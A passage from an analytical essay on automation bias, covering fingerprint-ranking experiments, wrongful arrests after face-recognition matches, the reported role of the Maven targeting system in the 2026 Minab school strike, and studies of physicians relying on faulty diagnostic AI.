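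When the right print was on the list, examiners failed to identify it 27.4 per cent of the time. They missed it in 26.2 per cent of cases when it was at the top, 31.3 per cent when it was near the bottom and 26.3 per cent when it was last, but these differences were not statistically significant. They spent longer on the right print when it was at the top. They made more mistakes in quick comparisons, particularly when the match was lower on the list.

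Examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of candidates in the top two places. In 37 of these cases, they reported more than one match on the same list. No list could contain more than one, so they had probably pressed the wrong button. The other 12 were also concentrated near the top of the lists.

This pattern does not prove that the ranking misled anyone, because the computer puts the closest look-alikes at the top, and examiners could mistake them for a match anywhere on the list. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners sometimes chose a false match when the real one was further down the same list. This suggests that the ranking influenced them, but it happened only a few times. On the 20-candidate lists it happened four times, and none of those cases remains once probable button errors are removed.

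Two further experiments gave mixed results. In one, which included shuffled lists, 31 false identifications again clustered near the top of the list. In the other, the position of the right print had no significant effect by itself on misses or comparison times. Changing the computer's numerical scores had no consistent effect on misses. The evidence is therefore fairly good that a ranking can affect how examiners divide their attention, but weaker that it changes their conclusions. A bias toward top-ranked candidates would not explain Mayfield's case, since three candidates ranked above him.

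### A face match followed by a line-up

Face recognition software searches a collection of photographs for the faces most like the one in a given picture. If the police then show a witness a face the software found, the witness may identify that person because of the same resemblance, and the police can mistake this for independent evidence.

In Detroit this led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, as White reports in the Associated Press article *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. Police investigating a carjacking ran video from a petrol station through face recognition software, which led them to an old photograph of Woodruff. They showed the victim a line-up containing that photograph and pictures of other women, and the victim picked Woodruff. An officer then prepared an arrest warrant. In February 2023 police arrested Woodruff at home while she was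 getting children ready for school. She was eight months pregnant and spent 10 hours in jail. The police later admitted that they had the wrong person, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

There were nominally two identifications, one by software and one by the victim. The victim's memory was a separate source of information, but it was open to the same error as the software. If an innocent woman looks enough like the person in the video for the software to match them, the victim may well mistake her for that person too.

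A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose the face match leaves a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1:4) that the police have the right woman, and that the victim would pick the real culprit 60 per cent of the time. If the police found an innocent suspect for reasons unrelated to her face, the victim might pick her 10 per cent of the time. The pick would then have a likelihood ratio of six and raise the probability that the police have the right woman to 60 per cent. But if the software selected an innocent suspect because she looks like the culprit, the victim might pick her 40 per cent of the time. The ratio would then be 1.5, and the probability would rise only to about 27 per cent.

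In *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2024), the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, told the court that the police's reliance on flawed technology had tainted the investigation and that the arrest lacked probable cause, the evidence American police need to arrest someone. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but ruled for the officer without a trial (U.S. District Court, *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). According to White, Levy found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that probable cause was missing. The lawyer said he would appeal.

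The software's answer did not depend on what the police believed about Woodruff, so this was one-way deference, with a witness in between.

### Contrary evidence and the number of known cases

Police have also explained away evidence against a face match, much as the FBI did with the Spanish report. In September 2023, software at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched a visitor named Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer, Richard Jager, phoned his sergeant about the conflict, and the sergeant told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could settle the matter. Jager said he suspected that Killinger had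 accomplices at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. He testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened.

This is the strong form of automation bias, because Jager knew about the licence. To trust the software anyway, he had to believe in a conspiracy that made the licence worthless as evidence, just as the FBI's theory that Mayfield had travelled under a false name made his lack of travel records worthless.

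Robert Dillon sued in June 2026, alleging a similar failure. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* quotes his complaint, which says that instead of testing the facial recognition match, "the officers built a case to confirm it". The suspect was supposedly a regular customer at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. These are one side's allegations, and the ACLU helped draft them.

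Police can decline to act on a face match. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in custody over bank thefts in North Dakota after police in Fargo acted on a match. According to her lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match but did not seek charges because nothing corroborated it. In March 2026, Fargo officials acknowledged investigative errors, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

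The same article, from September 2026, gives the latest count. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research and advocacy group, knows of at least 16 people whom police have wrongfully arrested because of a face match. The true number is probably higher, because Nate Freed-Wessler of the ACLU says that police sometimes deliberately leave their use of AI out of their notes. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many arrests began with a face search. The number of searches is a poor substitute because many lead to no arrest. Police had made about 2 million searches with one product, Clearview AI, by mid-2024.

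### Rules that require corroboration

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the ruling allows Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue his suit against Detective Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing.

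*Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article on the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, gives more detail on the allegations. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspect cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Kilmer ran a picture of the man's face through the software, which returned a police photograph of Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer then swore in a criminal complaint that he had found the photograph "using investigative tools" and that it matched the man on the video. Osorio allegedly had little in common with that man except being Black and having facial hair. Police arrested Osorio in January 2025 and held him for about two weeks. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after Osorio showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

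Kilmer's comparison of the photograph with the video looked like a second identification, but he made it after the software had identified the person to compare. The complaint did not mention the software, so whoever issued the warrant could not consider this. The judge thought there was good reason to believe that the warrant would have been refused if the complaint had given a full account.

A Cleveland judge found a similar omission in January 2025. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that a search had returned eight photographs, only two of them of the suspect. When the police applied for a search warrant, they did not mention the software or the other faces. The judge compared the match to an anonymous tip, which cannot justify a search by itself, and excluded the evidence. Prosecutors appealed. The ruling established only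 that the police had not given enough reason to search the suspect's home, not that they had the wrong man.

Most written rules limit how far police can rely on a face recognition match. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) model policy for police, revised that May, states that face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3564*, a 2026 bill, would stop a match from being the only basis for an arrest or search warrant. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill limiting the use of matches in arrest warrants.

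Police can ignore rules of this kind. The Florence department already had a policy that a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation, and Osorio still went to jail. A rule against relying only on a match also may not require the additional evidence to be independent. If a witness picks the software's candidate from a line-up, that identification may satisfy the rule even though it repeats the software's mistake.

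Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested over a shoplifting case, objected to California's AB 1814, which would ban police from using a face match as the sole basis for an arrest. In Biometric Update's *California bill on police use of facial recognition passes second reading*, he points out that the police in his case "did exactly what AB 1814 would require them to do". They had a photo line-up as well as a face match, so the ban would not have helped him.

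### Remedies and their costs

The Inspector General recommended that fingerprint examiners record the features of a crime-scene print before comparing it with anyone's. They could still revise their analysis afterwards, but the record would show which features they had noticed only after seeing the suspect's print, and they could give those less weight. Green's original marks are the best evidence that this might help, because his first reading was usually better than his later one. However, four points in a single print are too few to test the method, and Green had a partial record and chose to ignore it.

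Fuller records take time, and the Inspector General warned that the laboratory would need many more staff or a smaller caseload. Most of the work would also be wasted on searches that found nobody. As a compromise, examiners could look briefly through the candidates, put any promising one aside, and finish the record before returning to that candidate. This would save time, but the examiner would already have seen the candidate, which could cause some of the influence that the record is meant to prevent.

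Another remedy is blind verification, a second check by someone who does not know the first conclusion. FBI review teams proposed one blind check in each laboratory report, with decoy prints mixed in and up to 10 per cent of the packages containing difficult non-matches. The Inspector General preferred to scatter decoys among all verifications, because otherwise verifiers could tell which check was the test and be less careful with the rest. Someone other than the original examiner would choose the decoys. One adviser doubted that the laboratory could find enough similar prints to make the decoys challenging.

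It is uncertain whether a blind check would have saved Mayfield. The Inspector General found no compelling evidence that knowing Green's conclusion had biased Massey, partly because Moses made the same mistake and had no reason to protect an FBI colleague. But Moses also knew the FBI's conclusion, and he later described the moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error therefore shows that an outsider could go wrong, but not that an examiner unaware of the FBI's conclusion would have. Even so, the ten similar points might have misled a blind examiner too.

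The laboratory rechecked 16 earlier identifications that had come from computer searches of digital images. The examiners, who did not know the first results, confirmed all 16. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because even if one in ten such identifications had been wrong, a sample of 16 would have contained no errors about 19 per cent of the time. The sample was also only slightly more than 1 per cent of the identifications made through such searches.

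A simpler idea is to hide the computer's ranking by shuffling the candidates. In Dror and Wertheim's second experiment, the odds of missing the right print were about 47 per cent higher on shuffled lists, which suggests that shuffling could do harm. There was no such effect in their third experiment.

White reports that Detroit police will not make arrests based on line-ups generated from a face search, a stricter rule than a ban on relying on the match alone. The rule follows Woodruff's arrest and a 2024 settlement with Williams, who received $300,000. According to the Royal Examiner, a local news site, the settlement also requires police to investigate further after a match before going to a witness.

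There appear to be no figures on how many wrongful arrests this has prevented or how many correct leads police have lost because of it. Some guilty people will presumably go free because the police had only a match and a witness who recognised the face. But checking for independent evidence sometimes takes little effort. Osorio had been at work in another state, and the lawsuits say that Lipps and Dillon lived far from the crimes and had no connection with them. Work, travel and bank records are independent evidence because they do not depend on anyone's appearance.

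## The strike on a school in Minab in 2026

On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Independent evidence was easy to find here too, since the school had a website and was active on social media, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). But the US military's targeting records still listed the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. The officers who prepared the campaign relied on Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, and how much the platform contributed to the error is still in dispute.

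The strike came at about 10:45 a.m. on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present. Counts of the dead vary. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International reported 156 people, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A Bulgarian article, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, attributes the same 156 and 120 to local prosecutors, so these may be the same count. In March the Washington Post reported at least 175 dead, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also carried. In October Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

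### An investigation that nobody has published

An Air Force general from outside Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war, submitted the findings of an investigation in April. In mid-October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times). Members of Congress were trying to force its release. On 22 November the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026), summarising The Atlantic, wrote that the causes of the strike had still not been named.

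Almost everything known about the findings therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and a few other outlets. Some may have spoken to more than one outlet, so articles that agree may not independently confirm the findings.

The evidence that the missiles were American is much stronger. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. A weapons specialist told NPR, in a report carried by WYSU (2026), that no other country in the conflict used Tomahawks. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that within a week the military's own first assessments pointed to the United States. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he said old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but he doubted that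 any report could be conclusive.

### How the old label survived

The school building once stood inside the IRGC compound. Amnesty analyzed satellite images and found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own entrance, and a playground and sports markings were visible from above years before the war.

In 2019, an intelligence analyst examining possible targets noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Others reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

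That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Centcom created the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for both systems, sources told CNN, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Officers are supposed to check the agency's older data against newer imagery. But Iran's navy had not been a priority for the agency, which paid more attention to Iran's missiles and to China and North Korea, the New York Times reported in the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

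Old imagery explains only part of the mistake. The New York Times found that targeting officials were using seven-year-old pictures, which would date from about 2019. The wall had been there for at least three years by then. If those dates are right, even the outdated pictures showed a site that no longer matched its older label. A wall doesn't prove that a building is a school, but the analyst saw enough in 2019 to write a remark.

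The repeated reviews may have made the label seem better tested than it was. Suppose a reviewer misses a wrong label one time in ten. If three reviewers consult different sources and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. If the second and third accept the database entry that the first left unchanged, the chance that all three miss it stays at one in ten. Nobody has disclosed how the later reviewers in this case worked.

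### What Maven did with the label

Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted communications in one display. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it replaced "eight or nine systems" that commanders would otherwise have to consult, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven can also suggest and rank targets, and propose which unit and weapon to use against each.

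Part of this work involves Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Accounts of its role differ. Military Times reported that Claude helps rank targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes, while The New York Times reported that it does not directly create targets.

Maven probably did not discover the Minab site. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by Semafor, Albergotti (2026) cites former military leaders on how the United States chooses fixed targets. A known IRGC compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which people select in advance from intelligence and satellite images, and it was probably on a list the military had compiled over decades. The AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also stresses that no reporting establishes that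 an AI system chose the school by itself.

When Maven presented the site as an IRGC facility, it was most likely repeating the database. A planner could easily have missed this. When a display is known to combine satellite data, radar and intercepted messages, a target on it seems to have several sources behind it, even if its label comes from one old record. A legal justification drafted by Claude would have had the same weakness, because it would have restated that record in new words. No published account says whether Claude drafted one for this strike.

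### The review before the first strikes

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The targets were reviewed beforehand, but those reviews were hurried too. Hindustan Times, summarising Bloomberg's investigation, reports that the administration's order for an overwhelming assault shortened the time available to finalise the targets. Political leaders chose this pace, though software made it easier to achieve.

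Somebody might have caught the error at several points. Albergotti writes that reviewers normally check targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something looks odd they can ask for software to compare old and new images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone asked. Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional review of new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it remains unclear whether Centcom ordered it.

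CNN reported in July that the military's platform for developing targets contained alerts that information needed rechecking, and that senior commanders set them aside. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's findings, including that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and had not reached all the others. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders went ahead for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

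If a large share of the records were old, the alerts would have been easy to dismiss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that an alert appears on all five and on 40 per cent of the other 995. Only five of the 403 alerts, about 1.2 per cent, will concern a wrong target. A commander in a hurry can reasonably think that the target behind any one alert is almost certainly correct, but a commander who dismisses all 403 alerts for that reason will approve all five wrong targets.

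### Staff relied on Maven, and Maven relied on the records

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are accurate, staff were relying on the software to catch bad records, but its accuracy depended on people keeping those records correct.

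An expectation like this makes the absence of a warning look like evidence. A system that does not check for outdated records will give no warning about them whether a site is a barracks or a school, so the absence of a warning has a likelihood ratio of one and does not help tell the two apart. Staff who believed that Maven was checking would have taken it as a sign that the target was valid.

Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts seem to conflict. CNN describes commanders who overrode warnings, which is close to the opposite of automation bias, while Bloomberg describes staff who were waiting for a warning. Both could be true of different people. Commanders may have seen the alerts in one system while staff who worked mainly in Maven did not, or the alerts may have covered the age of a record but not a conflict between the record and a picture. Nobody has published what each person saw on screen,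 but if everyone who handled the target saw that its record was old, the error had much more to do with haste than with reliance on Maven.

### The loss of an outside check

Under President Biden, the Pentagon set up a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response to prevent this sort of error by improving the planning of attacks and assessing the harm afterwards. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that about 200 people once worked on the programme and that the Trump administration eliminated around 90 per cent of it. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign.

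That cut could have greatly reduced the time available for each target. By a rough calculation, ten people working 12 hours a day for the two days before the war would have had about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, which is enough time to search for a school's website. One person would have had less than a minute and a half.

A full team might not have saved the school. Staff who consulted only MIDB would have found the same wrong label as everyone else. They would have been useful if they had checked other sources, as careful targeting is supposed to require. The Intercept (2026) quotes a description of normal practice in which officers corroborate one source with other intelligence and study the target and nearby civilians in as close to real time as possible. But the officials cited by Bloomberg counted the staff cuts among the problems that contributed to the strike.

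### Who or what was to blame?

Within days, people suspected that AI had played a part in the strike. On 12 March, more than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target and whether a human had verified the target.

Six days later, Albergotti responded in an article that people were at fault. The article's sources, former military officials and others familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed the large human effort that produces target lists. They said analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because even an internet search could have prevented it.

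The first half of this argument is well supported, but the second half concerns a system that nobody was using. An AI model that searched the web for every target might well have found the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. However, there is no sign that Maven ran such searches, and Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time.

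Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, blames the way the Pentagon makes decisions. Crootof, a law professor, points out that American forces killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and ten civilians there in 2021. In both cases, by this account, confirmation bias led operators to read ambiguous information as evidence of a legitimate target. So the United States did not need a system like Maven to make terrible targeting errors. Crootof does not treat AI as harmless, though, and warns that it can spread the effects of bad data faster and make people overconfident. (The article also cites the Vincennes as a case of automation bias and writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner, but a member of the crew typed the "F-14" label.)

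Both articles came out months before Bloomberg described the investigators' findings, so neither could take account of the reported over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. This can be consistent with over-reliance, because software can work as its makers intended while people trust it to do something it was never built to do. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published the training material or contracts that would help show whether either did enough to make Maven's limits clear to its users.

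All the parties also have something to protect. Palantir sells the system under a Pentagon contract worth $1.3 billion. Officers who approved the target might prefer to blame the software, and people who favour military AI might prefer to blame old databases. The unpublished report therefore matters more than it would if somebody neutral had spoken.

There is good evidence that people, not AI, created the wrong label long before the war and failed to correct it. It is fairly clear that Maven was part of the process that quickly carried such labels to commanders. The claim that staff relied on it too much is plausible but rests on unnamed officials' descriptions of the investigation. To establish that this reliance caused the strike, investigators would have to show that the same staff would have checked the site properly without Maven, and the earlier strikes in Afghanistan give reason to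 doubt that they would have. Nothing published so far supports the stronger claim that an AI model picked out the school or mistook it for a military building.

### Did human approval feed back into the machine?

A closed loop of belief would require people and the machine to influence each other. The machine's output clearly influenced people. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the target list if the record had identified it as a school.

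Human observation did not influence the machine in return. In 2019, one person formed a different belief about the site and wrote it down, but the system holding that record was not connected to the targeting database, so the database stayed the same. A connection between the two might have brought this new observation to the machine and saved the school.

No published account describes approvals that raised a target's rank in Maven or made its label look more certain. Albergotti, a journalist, compares the system to a food-delivery app that recommends "the sites it thinks you'd like to hit", but offers no evidence that it works that way. If Maven did learn from commanders' choices, their approvals could influence its later suggestions, but this would explain little about a fixed site that had been on record for years.

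CNN's report suggests that reviews leaving the label unchanged were not counted as fresh confirmations, because the platform was still warning that information on targets needed checking again. If they had been counted, the database would have looked more reliable each time somebody failed to check it, creating a slower feedback loop.

The strike therefore looks like mutual reliance combined with one-way deference to an old record. In Minab, people made the first mistake and the software passed it on, whereas in the Patriot shootdowns the computer made the first mistake by misreading what its radar detected. This judgement could prove wrong if Maven's logs showed that approvals had altered its scores.

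After the strike, outside evidence reached the military, and commanders did not have to infer success as Annett and Giordano feared. Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that American missiles had hit the school. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the next stage, a fuller review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence. They also said that Centcom had restricted access to what the investigators learned from interviews, some of which could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the fuller review and that the two could not take place together.

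### The checking tools that Palantir added

Palantir built new tools after the attack came to light. A source told Bloomberg that the tools recheck the underlying intelligence, search for anything that should disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Some Centcom staff had reportedly thought Maven was already doing much the same job. In June the Pentagon announced a similar AI project of its own. Targeting experts had suggested, for example, automatically checking targets against public sources such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatches.

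No results from either effort are public, so outsiders cannot tell how many targets the tools have flagged, how often the flags were right, or whether any commander has cancelled a strike because of a flag. The only direct evidence that Palantir's tools exist is a description from one unnamed source.

The value of these tools will depend first on which sources they use. A tool that compares MIDB with itself can find old dates and contradictory entries but will miss a wrong label that is consistent throughout. A tool that also uses current satellite images or a school's website has evidence that is independent of the database and its mistakes. A link to the system that held the 2019 remark would also have helped.

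False alarms matter almost as much. In the invented example, the alerts for old records marked 403 of 1,000 targets. Suppose that a new tool catches four of the five wrong targets and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 54 targets, of which about one in 13 will be wrong, and a small staff could examine all 54 by hand in a day or two. One wrong target will remain among the 946 or so unflagged ones. The absence of a flag is now real evidence that a target is correct, since it cuts the chance of an error from one in 200 to about one in 950. But if reviewers stop looking at unflagged targets altogether, nobody will find the remaining error before the strike.

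Better flags would also have to reach someone with the time and authority to act on them. According to CNN, commanders already had a warning that the intelligence was old but approved the strikes anyway.

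## Physicians working with diagnostic AI that fails

Medical researchers can experiment with what an AI tells physicians, whereas nobody can rerun the Minab strike with a different warning on the screen. The researchers give physicians cases with known answers, decide when the AI will be wrong, and record what the physicians conclude. The groups are usually small and the tasks artificial, and most of the experiments measure only the AI's influence on the physician.

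### The heart-sound experiment

In November 2026 the journal npj Digital Medicine published a randomised study of 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with an AI's help. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps, from 90 per cent to 60, then 50 and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58 per cent. Only six physicians (12.5 per cent) remarked unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 18 (37.5 per cent) said so when the researchers asked directly.

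The physicians did not always follow the AI. At the start, they would have scored about 90 per cent by copying its answers, but they scored lower, so they were already rejecting some good advice. In the last block, all of the AI's answers were wrong, and the physicians still answered correctly more than half the time. But most of them rejected individual answers without concluding that the system had failed.

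The physicians could have noticed the AI's failure from their disagreements with it alone. In a simpler, invented task with two possible answers, suppose a physician working alone is right 80 per cent of the time and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the physician's. The two will disagree on 26 per cent of cases when the AI is 90 per cent reliable, 44 per cent when it is 60 per cent reliable, 50 per cent when it is 50 per cent reliable, and 80 per cent when it is always wrong. The drop from 60 to 50 per cent reliability would be almost impossible to notice, but the drop from 50 per cent to zero should be obvious. Even then, a physician who never learns the right answers might blame difficult recordings or their own hearing.

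In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from confusing material rather than the AI's bad advice. Neely adds that 38 per cent of the participants were still in training and that real systems seldom fail so abruptly. The AI could influence the physicians, but they could not influence it, because the researchers decided when it would be wrong.

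An older experiment found a steeper drop. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI, which was right on the first ten and wrong on 12 of the other 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, reports that very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked at brain scans that an AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only seven with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times.

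### Does it help to answer first?

Cognitive forcing is a common proposal for keeping people alert. With AI, this means making them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. One group in the heart-sound study did this. According to Neely, it did not improve their performance, and in the last block they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

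One possible reason is that an early answer becomes a belief to defend. If the AI then gives the same wrong answer, the physician takes it as confirmation and stops looking. In a task with two possible answers, an AI that is always wrong will do this every time the physician makes a mistake. Suppose a physician's first answer is right on 70 of 100 recordings. The AI will match all 30 errors and contradict all 70 correct readings. If the physician keeps the 30 errors and gives way on 18 of the 70, the final score is 52. (I chose the numbers to match the result, and others would match it too.)

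However, stubbornness alone cannot explain why the group did worse, unless many of its first answers were already wrong. Physicians who defend their early answers should also defend the correct ones, which would help them against an AI that is always wrong. The mismatched cues may have misled physicians who had to answer without help, or being contradicted after committing to an answer may have made them doubt themselves more. With only 48 physicians, part of the 13-point gap may also be chance.

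Other evidence on cognitive forcing is mixed. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) concluded that it can reduce over-reliance on AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial in which one form of it did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. The same paper argues that a second reader makes diagnosis safer only if it errs on different cases from the first, and having the physician answer first does not ensure this.

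### When the AI repeats a physician's mistake

An experiment with 28 pathology experts compared AI advice that matched their errors with advice that did not. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, which affects the reliability of later genetic tests. Two weeks later they repeated the estimates with predictions from a working AI model that was accurate on about half the images.

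*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) looked at cases where both of an expert's estimates were off by more than five percentage points. In 78 of these, the AI's prediction was within 15 points of the first estimate and wrong in the same direction. In another 139, it was further away.

| | AI close to the expert's error | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
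| Weight of the AI's prediction | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

When the AI's output resembled their own mistake, the experts gave it more weight and felt more confident in the result. Rosbach and colleagues call this false confirmation.

The confidence figures fit that description but do not prove it. Some images may be clearer than others, which would lead experts and software to similar estimates and make the experts confident without the software's help. The weights are also hard to estimate when the expert's and the software's estimates are close, because the final estimate will be near both. A simpler measure of how far experts moved towards the AI differed less, at 0.55 against 0.49. The experts had made their first estimates two weeks earlier, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they defend an answer they have just given.

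*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, covers the opposite case, in which a wrong AI estimate contradicts a correct reading. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of 560 assessments, experts moved their estimate across that threshold to the AI's side. They corrected an error in 29 cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, about 7 per cent of all assessments. No expert repeated the task without the AI, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

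A ten-second countdown made such reversals worse but not more frequent, raising the average error from 19 to 28 percentage points. Hurried experts relied more on the AI in general, and their acceptance of its estimate was less strongly linked to how close it was to their own first estimate. This suggests that haste encourages automation bias more than confirmation bias.

Neither analysis shows how often people would have made the AI's mistake anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer, because the AI also produced suggestions in consultations where physicians could not see them. Physicians made the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9 per cent) when its wrong suggestion was visible, and in 19 of 47 (40.4 per cent) when it was hidden.

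The difference was not statistically significant, but taken at face value, it means that roughly seven in ten of the shared errors would have occurred without the AI's influence. Someone reading only the records of the assisted consultations might have attributed all 29 to automation bias.

### AI assistance usually improves diagnosis

These failures should be weighed against a larger number of successes. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* covers 1,300 assessments of ear images. With the AI's help, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, a net gain in accuracy of 26 percentage points. The AI had contradicted the clinician in only 13 of those 46 cases. In the other 33, the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis and the clinician changed it anyway, so the AI's answer cannot have misled them.

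In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI assistance raised pathologists' accuracy from 83.2 to 91.7 per cent. But when the AI was wrong, their final diagnosis was right in only 26 of 120 readings. The pathologists' review therefore gave little protection against the AI's errors, though the figure doesn't measure how often they deferred to the AI, because some of those cases were hard for everyone. An analysis of 43 clinical trials, reported in Knowable Magazine, found that AI-assisted colonoscopies reveal more polyps than conventional ones.

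People do not always trust a machine more than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first reading of a mammogram was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from an AI instead of a person. But final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 against 85.0 per cent), because the AI raised too many false alarms at the chosen threshold. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) notes that radiologists can also give AI predictions too little weight while overlooking how much those predictions repeat what the radiologists already know.

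Working with AI can even teach clinicians to need it less. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied real consultations in which an AI warned clinicians of possible errors. Over time, the clinicians made fewer of the mistakes that triggered its most serious alerts, even before it had warned them. They probably improved rather than just learning to satisfy the software, because its severity ratings corresponded to those of physicians who graded the cases.

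### Giving the AI the physician's answer

Physicians may tell a chatbot what they think, so it can repeat their errors back to them in a way that an image classifier usually can't. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American physicians used a customised version of GPT-4. Some consulted it from the start, while others first worked out their own answers and then pasted them in with the case description. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view.

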